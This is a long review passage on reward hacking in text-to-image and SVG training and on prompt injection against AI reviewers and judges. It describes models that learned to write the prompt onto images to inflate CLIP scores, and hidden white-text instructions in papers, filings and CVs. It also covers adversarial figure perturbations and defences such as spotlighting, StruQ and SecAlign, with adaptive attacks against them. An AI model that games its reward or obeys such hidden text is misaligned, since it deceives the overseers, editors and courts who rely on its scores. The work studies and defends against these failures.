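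### The prompt written into a vector drawing

In the second case, from May 2025, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues trained language models to write SVG files, which store a picture as code for shapes, colours and text (*Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*). To draw from written descriptions, they used Qwen3-8B, a text-only model. It wrote several SVG files for each description, software turned them into images, and a reward model scored the images. As in DDPO, training made the model more likely to produce files that scored above the average for their description.

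One of the rewards was the CLIP similarity between the image and the description. The model learned to raise it by using SVG's text command to print the exact description on the picture. This is the same manipulation as FRAME's instruction overlay, but the model discovered it during training, without a researcher suggesting it. It was also easier to discover than the turtle caption, because a diffusion model has to form each letter out of pixels, whereas a language model that writes SVG code can copy the description into a single command, with perfect spelling.

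Rodriguez and colleagues responded by removing text elements that displayed the prompt before rendering the SVG code as an image. They also added a vision-language model as a judge to make the reward less dependent on CLIP. Removing the text is the more convincing measure, since vision-language judges can also give credit for a caption. It works because SVG code labels text as text. Photographs have no such labels, and even in SVG a model could in principle draw letters as ordinary shapes.

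After training on photograph captions with the vision-language judge, the model's average accuracy on one test set rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored this test, and the judge used in training was the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Since perturbations transfer between models of this family, the evaluator may share some of the errors that training exploited. Ratings from people or an unrelated model would be stronger evidence that the drawings had improved.

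The researchers found two more exploits, neither of which involved writing text for a judge or a judge misreading anything. In one, the model set the canvas to a tiny size, and the software shrank the reference image to match, which removed most of the detail where the two images could differ. Rendering at the reference image's size fixed this. In the other, a bonus for short code led the model to write ever shorter files until its output became unusable. The researchers gave that bonus less weight early in training and gradually increased it.

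### Damage that the reward models overlook

A study from January 2026 examined reward hacking more broadly. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the open generator Janus-Pro with three rewards and one combination:

- HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which images people prefer.
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
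- ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to assess whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and GDino together.

Each reward mainly improved the measures closest to it. Training on GDino or ORM raised the generator's scores for matching the prompt and lowered its scores for aesthetics and human preference. Training on HPS did the reverse. HPS also led to garish colours, while GDino and ORM led to plain scenes centred on one object. Combining HPS and GDino made the results more balanced, but the images were still oversaturated and unrealistic.

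All four settings also produced structural damage, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards allowed this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with visible damage and one without. They counted how often a reward model gave the undamaged image the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Results for eight existing models ranged from 39% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. HPS reached 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance with this many pairs.

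A caption like the turtle one raises the score, so training reinforces it. The damage usually didn't affect the score, as ORM scored both images the same in 149 of the 202 pairs. A flaw that doesn't affect the score isn't rewarded, but it can spread as a side effect of other changes because it isn't penalised either. Hong and colleagues call both situations reward hacking. Only raising the score resembles an attack on the judge, and they don't list written text among the artefacts they found.

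*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes another example without text, from a generator trained on HPSv3, a later version of HPS. When the prompt asked only for a conical chef's hat behind a snowball, the generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score.

### How often training produces written text

The turtle and SVG cases show that optimisation alone can find the weakness that text overlays exploit. A developer who doesn't know about typographic attacks could therefore train a generator on a public benchmark's judge in good faith and still end up with inflated scores on that benchmark.

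Neither case shows how common this behaviour is. Black and colleagues present an example, and Rodriguez and colleagues call it common in their setting but give no rate. Both groups used judges that were especially easily influenced by written words, an early LLaVA model and CLIP.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues worked with two strong open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. They observed that some reward models encourage "unrequested garbled text", so unwanted lettering is still a problem in current training. But garbled text may not give the judge any information about the picture. It could raise scores because images with lettering resemble the posters and designs that people like, which would make it more like HPS's bright colours than a false caption. Current generators spell much better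 than Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they could more easily write a convincing caption if a judge rewarded it.

### Stopping early and staying close to the original

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the images deteriorate. Black and colleagues did this by looking through saved versions of each generator and choosing the last good one. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* points out that early stopping leaves the causes of reward hacking in place. Early stopping also requires someone to notice the deterioration, which is harder when a judge's score is the only measure.

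Another common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the trained generator's output moves away from the original's. Black and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the penalty may work no better in practice than stopping training early. It also slows learning. Rodriguez and colleagues switched it off because rewards rose further without it, so their experiments don't show whether it would have prevented the copied prompts.

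### Adding a reward for undamaged images

Hong and colleagues added a reward, ArtifactReward, to penalise structural damage. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and use the probability of "No", relative to "Yes", as the score. They refined the question's wording automatically, using about 200 example images. ArtifactReward was correct on 80% of the 202 pairs.

They then repeated the training with this reward added. The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates the images. The overall score is 70% matching the prompt, 20% realism and 10% aesthetics. Before training, the generator scored 0.547 for realism, 0.553 for aesthetics and 0.469 overall. Each cell shows two scores, the first after training without ArtifactReward and the second after training with it.

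| Training reward | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| GDino | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 | 0.516 → 0.523 |

Training on HPS alone left this generator worse overall than before training, and adding ArtifactReward reversed the decline. Realism improved in every row, though aesthetics usually got somewhat worse. The smaller, one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro improved overall under every reward even without ArtifactReward, so reward hacking doesn't always outweigh the benefits of training.

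ArtifactReward is itself a multimodal judge that answers a yes-or-no question, and the generator trains against it. With longer training, the generator could learn to exploit this judge's errors too. The question is about lighting, blending and object placement, so ArtifactReward might not penalise a neatly written caption.

### Smoothing the reward

Kim and Sim leave the reward model as it is and change how training uses it. They reason that a reward is least reliable where it is "sharp", meaning that a tiny change to the image alters the score a lot. During one training run, they measured sharpness as the drop in score after a small change to the image in the direction that lowers the score most. As sharpness rose, the images' scores from two other preference models fell, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Both trends could reflect the length of training, so these figures alone don't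 show that sharpness causes the decline.

Their method, RSA-FT, replaces the reward with its lowest value among slightly altered versions of the image:

$$\tilde{r}(x, c) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x + \delta, c)$$

An image now gets a high reward only if slightly altered versions of it do too. Checking all of them would take too long, so the method alters the image by one step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest and measures the reward there. It also makes a similar small change to the generator's weights.

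Kim and Sim trained several generators on HPSv2 and used PickScore, another preference model, as one of their checks. The table gives two of their results on the HPSv2 test prompts. AlignProp and DRTune are existing training methods that use the reward's gradients.

| Generator and method | Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | With RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignProp | HPSv2.1 | 23.57 | 24.93 | 32.02 |
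| | PickScore | 20.55 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune | HPSv2.1 | 30.48 | 31.31 | 31.86 |
| | PickScore | 22.40 | 22.33 | 22.41 |

In both cases, ordinary training raised HPSv2.1 and lowered PickScore, as expected from reward hacking. RSA-FT raised both. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, HPSv2.1 rose by a further seven points, so some of the benefit may come from more effective training rather than less hacking. With Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore only returned to its starting level. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but acknowledge that this is too few for firm conclusions.

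Smoothing the reward over small pixel changes should help most against fragile pixel patterns. Text such as a false caption stays legible after these changes, so the smoothed reward would probably remain high.

### Cancelling the reward when a detector finds an exploit

Ban and colleagues target unwanted text directly. Their main reward is a preference model trained on about five million human votes. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on that reward alone, the score kept rising after image quality had levelled off and begun to fall. So they had another model, Qwen3.6-27B, check each image for known exploits, including garbled text. Each check applies only to prompts where the feature it looks for would be a fault.

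Let $z$ be the image's preference reward relative to the average, and let $v$ be 1 if a check finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The reward used in training is

$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

If an image with garbled text scores 1.2 above the average, its preference reward falls to zero, but if it scores 0.5 below, the reward stays at −0.5. The main difference from ArtifactReward is that a clean image gets no bonus for passing the check. The generator can't raise its reward above the original preference score by optimizing for the detector, although it could still avoid the veto with an exploit the detector misses.

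The formula cancels only the preference reward. Ban and colleagues also reward images for the share of small yes-or-no questions about the prompt that a judge answers with "Yes". A caption that turned more of those answers into "Yes" would still raise the image's total reward, unless another reward penalised the extra text. A separate reward for avoiding unrequested content may do so, but it applies only to prompts that call for a strict reading.

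People compared the images without knowing which model had made them, so errors in an automated judge can't explain the final scores. FLUX.2-dev rose by 69 points on the Arena leaderboard, from 1133 to 1202. On the standard Elo scale, that means winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points, and the trained version's score has a stated uncertainty of 13 points. These gains come from the whole training recipe, so they don't show how much the veto contributed.

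## Hidden text and altered figures in documents under review

Anyone can see a caption that an image generator writes for its judge. A document's author can hide such text, because a document file can contain words that never appear on the page. Whether those words reach the judge depends on how the operator's software opens the file.

### Extracted text and page images

Papers, court filings and CVs usually arrive as PDF files. Unless it comes from a scanner, a PDF stores instructions for drawing each page rather than a picture of it. Each instruction to draw text specifies the characters and their font, size, position and colour. The characters make up the file's machine-readable text, called the text layer.

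An operator can give a multimodal judge a document as extracted text or as page images. To extract the text, a parser collects the characters and puts them in reading order, usually discarding their colour and size. To produce the images, a renderer follows the file's drawing instructions for each page, and the judge's vision encoder processes the result. Some systems combine the two, for example by sending the extracted text with cropped figures.

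White text on a white page survives only the first process. Let $c$ be the colour of the text, $b$ the colour of the background and $\alpha$ the fraction of a pixel that a letter covers. The renderer gives that pixel the colour

$$\alpha c + (1-\alpha)\,b$$

If $c$ equals $b$, the result is $b$ for every $\alpha$, so the page image is identical with and without the hidden sentence. A judge that receives only page images cannot detect it. The parser still outputs the sentence, and in the extracted text the invisible command looks the same as a line of the abstract.

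This protection holds only if the text and background colours match exactly. Slightly grey text leaves a faint trace in the page image, and LLaVA-NeXT-72B sometimes followed instructions in lettering that changed a photograph's colour values by at most 3%. Very small type also appears in the image, but at 150 dots per inch, one-point type is about two pixels tall, which is too small to read. A letter's height in pixels is roughly its size in points times the resolution, divided by 72.

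Other manipulations reach the judge only through the image:

| Manipulation | In the extracted text | In the page image |
|---|---|---|
| White text on a white page | Present | Absent |
| Microscopic text | Present | Present, but usually unreadable |
| Text over a figure in the figure's own colour | Present | Absent |
| Words that are part of a figure's pixels | Absent without OCR | Present |
| Optimised pixel changes to a figure | Absent | Present, perhaps weakened by resizing |

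A system that sends both forms is exposed to everything listed in the table. Hidden text isn't always a sign of manipulation, since scanning software often adds an invisible text layer to make pages searchable.

### PaperGuard: instructions in the text of a paper

*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, from June 2026, introduced PaperGuard, a benchmark of attacks on AI reviewers and detectors for those attacks. It contains 1,136 papers, 605 from the machine-learning conference ICLR and 531 from F1000Research, a publisher of mostly biomedical work. The researchers chose papers that reviewers had rejected or strongly criticised, so that an attack had room to raise the scores.

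The researchers extracted the main text of each paper with a parser and cropped the key figures by hand. For the text attack, they added one of 12 prompt variants at the beginning or end of the paper. Some variants demanded a favourable review. Others gave the model a senior role with the power to accept the paper, presented the praise as a sample review, or encoded the command to disguise it. The researchers apparently added these instructions after extraction, an approach that relies on the assumption that a parser would have passed them on.

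The reviewing model wrote a short review, labelling each sentence by topic and as positive or negative. It then gave eight scores from 1 to 10, including ones for soundness, originality, clarity and the paper overall. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised the overall score by at least one point. They also added up the changes in all eight scores. They give the largest possible total as 80, but each score can rise by at most 9, so the real maximum is 72.

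| Model | Attack success rate | Total score change | Positive labels | Negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | +14.1 | +1.1 | −2.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 76% | +10.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74% | +7.9 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 73% | +7.1 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | +6.7 | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | +9.4 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | +4.2 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
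| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46% | +5.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about 1.8 points on each of the eight scores. For most models, the number of criticisms fell much more than the amount of praise rose. Leaving out criticisms can raise a score because the reviewing prompt tells the model to cap a score at 7 if the paper has a notable weakness in that respect, and to deduct a point for each further weakness. A paper with three weaknesses in its methods should get at most 5 for soundness. If the model leaves out two of them, the limit rises to 7, and if it leaves out all three, it can give a 10. An editor might find the resulting review rather mild, but not necessarily false.

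### How much of the success rate is chance?

All the scores are whole numbers, so a one-point rise in the overall score counts as a success. The researchers also ran the models at a setting that leaves some randomness in their replies. A model might therefore give the same unaltered paper a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next, and the criterion would count this as a successful attack.

If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the overall scores from two independent runs on the same clean paper, a rise is as likely as a fall, and

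$$P(S_2 > S_1) = \frac{1 - P(S_1 = S_2)}{2}$$

If a model gave a paper its usual score 60% of the time, one point more 20% of the time and one point less 20% of the time, two runs would agree with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, so the second score would be higher 28% of the time without any attack. The real background rate could be much lower or higher, and the study doesn't report a second run on clean papers, which would measure it.

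The formula also shows that chance alone would raise scores in at most 50% of cases, even if two runs never agreed. Seven of the eight models exceeded that rate. The average score changes are better evidence than the success rates, because random rises and falls tend to cancel out over hundreds of papers. Instructions in the text clearly raised the scores these models gave, but an 80% success rate doesn't mean that the instruction caused the rise in 80% of cases.

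Attacks on DeepSeek, a small model, succeeded only 46% of the time, which the researchers attribute to unreadable replies rather than resistance. Software could read only about 62% of its replies. If the researchers counted every unreadable reply as a failed attack, the success rate among readable replies was 0.46/0.62, or about 74%, the same as Gemma's.

The researchers conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow instructions better. Apart from DeepSeek, though, the attack success rates in the table differ by at most 16 percentage points, and GPT-4.1 had a lower rate than three of the open models. In a separate test on 200 samples, Qwen3-8B and Gemma both had a rate of 95% before the researchers added a defence. Qwen's rate differed by 31 points between the two experiments, which is too much for a reliable ranking.

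A white-box attack on the text had similar success rates, 78% on Qwen3-8B and 52% on DeepSeek. The researchers computed strings that look like gibberish and added them to papers. They optimised the strings to make the model begin a review in the required format, rather than to give a high score. This could help DeepSeek produce readable replies, but it doesn't explain why either model became less critical. A comparison with random strings of the same length would show whether the optimisation mattered.

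### Smaller effects in a repeated test

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, found much less score inflation in about 40,000 grading trials. They had models grade 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers on five criteria worth up to two points each. The injected instruction to give full marks was either one sentence or a long paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. Each model graded every version of a paper ten times, including the version without an instruction, so ordinary variation between runs is much less of a problem than in PaperGuard.

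The instructions raised grades by an average of 2.6 percentage points (about a quarter of a point out of ten) across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5's grades hardly changed, but Gemini 3 Pro's grades for the research papers rose by more than ten percentage points when the long instruction came at the beginning or in the middle. Grades from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average. The least capable model was the easiest to manipulate in this test, whereas PaperGuard describes the opposite pattern.

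Different ways of counting successes don't fully explain the difference between the studies. In PaperGuard, the scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave rose by an average equivalent to about 18 points out of 100, while those from a larger Claude model barely changed in the grading trials. The two studies have no model in common. Their instructions also differed, and a demand for full marks regardless of quality is easier to recognise as illegitimate than a request for an encouraging review in the required format. PaperGuard's rule about weaknesses may also have magnified a small change in tone. Running the same models with both sets of prompts would show which of these factors matters most.

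Models that resisted an instruction almost never mentioned it. Across the three frontier families, they mentioned it in 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 0.1%. An operator can't infer from an ordinary-looking grade that the paper contained no such instruction.

Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ran 5,600 experiments on the ChatGPT and Gemini chatbots, which reviewers might use for help. The manuscripts were NeurIPS and ICLR papers published before November 2022, when capable language models were not yet widely available. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the beginning of the document had more influence, as they did on Gemini 3 Pro in the grading trials.

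These percentages measure compliance, and a chatbot can comply with an instruction without raising a score. But Torrielli and colleagues report that the manipulation reliably changed the tone of reviews and their recommendations on acceptance. They treat peer review as a contest between authors, reviewers and organisers, in which organisers can use the same technique to mark and detect reviews written by AI.

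Authors can influence an AI reviewer without hidden text. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly rewrites a paper's abstract to raise an AI reviewer's rating. The abstract makes up about 3.5% of the paper, and the experiments and conclusions stay the same. In one example, GPT-5.4 Mini changed its recommendation from borderline reject to borderline accept for each of three rewritten versions. One strategy exaggerated the paper's claims, but another kept their meaning, and an editor could hardly distinguish those edits from ordinary revision.

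### Altered figures

PaperGuard also tested whether changing only a figure could raise a paper's scores. On a random sample of 120 papers, it used the reviewing model's weights to optimise changes to a figure's pixels. The table gives the total rise across the eight scores for three standard methods. PGD and Auto-PGD limit how much each pixel can change, while Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest overall change that raises the score.

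| Model | PGD | Auto-PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +11.1 | +12.7 | +9.8 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | +12.8 | +14.1 | +9.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +12.6 | +14.0 | +9.2 |

These rises of 9 to 14 points match or exceed those that text instructions caused in most of the models tested. They are surprisingly large for changes to a figure, since the reviewer still receives the full text, weaknesses included. In RobustMLLMJudge, a strong optimised attack raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's written ratings of images by at most 4 points out of 100, whereas PGD here raised the same model's scores by the equivalent of about 16. The study doesn't state its limit on pixel changes, so a larger limit could explain some of the difference.

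The altered figures affected other models almost as much as the ones they were optimised on. Figures that the researchers optimised on LLaVA with PGD raised Janus-Pro's total score by 12.5 points, compared with 12.8 for figures optimised on Janus-Pro itself. PGD figures optimised on two of the small models added 7.4 to 8.9 points on three larger models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers infer that the models share visual features that the attack exploits. But any disturbance to a figure might make these models less critical, perhaps because they can no longer see its flaws. Testing random noise of the same strength would distinguish between the two explanations, but the study reports no such test.

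When the researchers resized and compressed the altered figures, as document software often does, PGD's average effect fell from 12.2 to 8.9 points. Compression disturbs a figure further, so the effect should not have shrunk if disturbance alone caused it. This favours the researchers' explanation, since at least part of the effect seems to depend on the exact pattern of pixels.

The models in these experiments received each figure as a separate image. A judge given whole pages would receive each figure at a smaller size, surrounded by text. The researchers leave that setting to future work. PaperGuard's threat model also includes adding a figure that contains written instructions, but the study reports no success rate for this attack.

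### The arXiv manuscripts of 2025

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Zhicheng Lin searched for phrases typical of such instructions and found 18 manuscripts, whose authors had hidden the text by making it white or microscopic (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025).

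Ten of the instructions asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three gave the reviewer an outline with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention, such as small formatting problems. These outlines would produce the effect PaperGuard measured, a review that looks complete but contains no serious criticism.

Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or, at that time, in published journal articles. The count of 18 is a minimum, because an author could include the instruction in the version sent to a conference, which the public never sees, and remove it before posting the paper elsewhere.

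There is only weak evidence that these particular instructions worked. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu and colleagues (2025) tried one of them in a simple test. The model mentioned weaknesses despite an instruction not to, and its review without the hidden text was already so favourable that there was little room for improvement. Lin found that hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

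Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, got a different result in an informal test described in *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*. The AI search engine Perplexity repeated the hidden praise as its own recommendation. ChatGPT at first objected because it recognised the manuscript as one of those already exposed, but became much more enthusiastic after a slight change to the hidden wording. Its objection seems to have come from the publicity, so it is poor evidence that ChatGPT could detect a new case.

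Nobody has publicly shown that any of the 18 instructions changed a decision on a paper. That would require evidence that a reviewer gave the manuscript to an AI model, that the model followed the instruction, and that an editor relied on the resulting review.

### Traps for AI reviewers

Some authors defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because the text requested praise. Such a request benefits the author if it works, and a positive review doesn't reveal whether an AI model wrote it. A trap should make the reviewer's use of AI obvious without helping the author, for example by instructing the model to review a completely different paper.

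This argument shows that the instructions made poor traps, but it doesn't establish what each author intended. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, and Lin suggests that authors copied them from one another. *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, traces the practice to a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested hidden prompts as protection against harsh AI reviews. Lin classes hiding such prompts as a questionable research practice, a category that doesn't require proof of intent.

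The economist Gans (2025), in *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, argues that manipulation can sometimes improve peer review, whatever the authors' motives. In his model, when detection is moderately likely, only weak papers contain hidden instructions. Finding them therefore gives the referee information about the paper's quality, which makes it worthwhile to read some papers personally. The benefit disappears once AI reviews reach intermediate quality, and strong detection is then the better policy.

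Conference organisers have since used hidden text to catch reviewers who upload submissions to chatbots, a practice banned by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes how NeurIPS organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review for the 2026 meeting. The instructions tell a language model to include certain phrases, such as "The claims of the paper", which the organisers can then look for in the review.

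A phrase this ordinary could also appear in a human-written review, so the trap depends on using several. If each of two phrases occurred independently in 1% of human-written reviews, both would occur in one out of 10,000. Among 50,000 such reviews, the trap would still wrongly flag about five. Rarer phrases would reduce this risk, but reviewers who checked their AI-written text would notice them more easily.

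ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, set a similar trap in 2026. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that it caught about 2% of authors, who had to review other submissions to submit their own, and that the organisers rejected their papers. Hidden text therefore influenced real decisions by exposing reviewers, not by inflating scores. The case is also good evidence that hidden text reaches reviewers' AI tools and that the tools follow it, at least when the instruction is only to include harmless phrases. They might be less likely to follow an instruction to give a high score.

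The NeurIPS trap also misled Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. He sometimes converts papers from PDF to Word, which made some of the hidden text visible. He withdrew his judgement after finding similar text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but Auer worries that others may have penalised papers without realising who had written it.

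### Published papers and court filings

By November 2026 hidden instructions had also turned up in journal publishing. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found one in a preprint's figure, in tiny type that exactly matched the colour of the graph. The instruction was to write a balanced but ultimately good review. Brown found it by searching the PDF for the word "ignore", so it was in the text layer even though it appeared to be part of a picture. An image of the page would not have shown it. The journal's version doesn't contain the text box, and it isn't clear which version the reviewers received.

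In the second case, the instruction remained in the published article. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation* describes a paper by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China, published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The data availability statement contained an instruction, in white text too small to read, to give an immediate positive review without criticism. The authors confirmed they had added it to the revised manuscript, and the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the article for breaching its policies.

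This is one of the clearest attempts on record because the authors admitted it. But the retraction notice doesn't say that a reviewer used AI or that the instruction affected a review. The authors had already revised the paper at the journal's request before they added the text, so it may have been close to acceptance anyway.

Techdirt, a technology blog, reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions to AI tools in court filings, then hidden more after being caught. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, had warned of this a year earlier. An AI assistant that summarises a brief reads its whole text layer, so one party could give the court's software instructions that neither the judge nor the opposing party sees. When lawyers tested the idea, some AI models reported the hidden text and others did not.

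An instruction in a filing can affect a case only if someone at the court uses an AI tool and relies on its output. The harm could go beyond a false score, because a biased summary could lead a judge to overlook an argument without any visible sign that something is missing. Lin mentions that some job applicants have hidden white text in their CVs to deceive screening software. Here too, the evidence documents attempts but doesn't show that anyone got a job this way.

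## Separating the judge's instructions from the submission

An injected instruction raises a score only if the judge treats part of the submission as an order. The most direct remedy is to make the judge treat everything the evaluated party supplies as material to assess. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, write this ideal as an equation. Let $x_{clean}$ be an input without an injected instruction, $x_{inj}$ the same input with one, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ the probabilities that the model gives to its possible replies. A perfectly separated model satisfies

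$$\pi(\cdot \mid x_{inj}) = \pi(\cdot \mid x_{clean})$$

A command to award full marks would then leave the score exactly where it was.

The equation describes a model that ignores the injected text. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from a model that reads such text as data without obeying it. A judge often needs to read the text this way. To assess a poster, for example, it has to read a slogan such as "Call now" and check the spelling. According to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which describes one of these defences, the method works only if the system is told which input to trust. This may be hard to decide for an agent, but a judge's operator can label the whole submission as untrusted.

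### Warnings, delimiters and marked text

The simplest methods change only the prompt. An operator can warn the model not to follow instructions in a document, and can also mark where the document starts and ends with symbols called delimiters. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested both on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and return a keyword. With no defence, GPT-3.5-Turbo obeyed that instruction about 60% of the time. The warning alone made almost no difference, while delimiters cut the rate by about half. But an attacker who knows the delimiters can forge them, and anyone can find the ones a public benchmark uses because its prompts are published.

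Hines and colleagues therefore recommend two stronger forms of spotlighting, their term for marking untrusted text. Datamarking marks the whole document by replacing every space with an unusual character. It reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo to about 3% for summaries and 8% for questions about a document, without lowering the model's accuracy on four ordinary language tests. Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which capable models can decode. It reduced the rates to 0% and 1.8%, respectively, but GPT-3.5-Turbo performed much worse on ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, while GPT-4 still performed well.

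Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting against attacks fixed in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested it against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. The standard attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better wordings succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human participants in a competition found another 265 attacks that worked. The paper describes a version of spotlighting that uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against, so these figures are weaker evidence about datamarking and encoding.

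*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's tests of a version of marking that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an untrusted email. The tests suggest that it helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that would otherwise make the model obey, which isn't quite how marking's inventors intended it to work.

Words inside a picture can't be broken up in this way, because the model never receives them as text tokens. An operator could draw a pattern over the entire image, but that would alter what the model is judging and mark the rest of the picture as much as the words. It would also give the model little new information, since the visual tokens already occupy a known place in the sequence.

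Warnings carry over to images more easily, because the operator can type a sentence about the image as a whole. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a study of adaptive attacks written on images, includes a system prompt stating that instructions in an image don't come from the user. In the 2024 experiments by Kimura and colleagues, a typed warning stopped most attacks on GPT-4V. Those attacks also had fixed wordings, so the result may be no more durable than the early results for text.

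*Render Before Reading* proposes converting all untrusted text into an image before the model sees it, because models were between 2 and 300 times less likely to act on an instruction in an image than on one in text. An operator could use this to protect a judge of papers or CVs, at least until developers train its model to follow instructions in images too. It can't help when the submissions are already images.

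### Training a model to respect two channels

A prompt leaves the model's habits unchanged. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, changed them by training, and one of their examples is a judge of CVs. StruQ has two parts. A front end takes the operator's prompt and the data separately, joins them with reserved tokens, and deletes any such tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The researchers then fine-tune a language model on ordinary examples and on attacked ones, which contain a further instruction in the data. In both cases, the training target is the answer to the operator's prompt, $y_w$:

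$$\mathcal{L}_{StruQ} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

Every handwritten attack then succeeded less than 2% of the time. Computed attacks succeeded more often. On a Llama model, the success rate fell from 97% to 9% for an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the injection, but only from 97% to 58% for one that uses the Llama model's gradients.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blame the training target. StruQ teaches the model the right answer but never shows it the wrong one, $y_l$, which follows the injected instruction. SecAlign trains on both with a method called direct preference optimisation:

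$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{inj})}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x_{inj})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{inj})}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x_{inj})}\right)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{ref}$ is the undefended model it started from, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as $\pi_\theta$ makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely than $\pi_{ref}$ does. Handwritten attacks succeeded 0% of the time. Computed attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, under a quarter of StruQ's rate.

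A judge may gain less from this change than a chatbot would. Chen and colleagues note that when a classifier has only a few possible outputs, encouraging the right one almost amounts to discouraging the others. A judge that can answer only "Yes" or "No" is close to being such a classifier, so StruQ's simpler target might work nearly as well for it.

Both methods did badly in later tests. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to attack StruQ, and it succeeded in every case, mostly with text that imitated system messages. Meta-SecAlign, the successor to SecAlign, had let through 2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but their search for attacks raised the success rate to 96%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with adaptive attacks succeeding up to 50.0% of the time against the defences, including Meta-SecAlign,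 that had looked strongest against fixed attacks.

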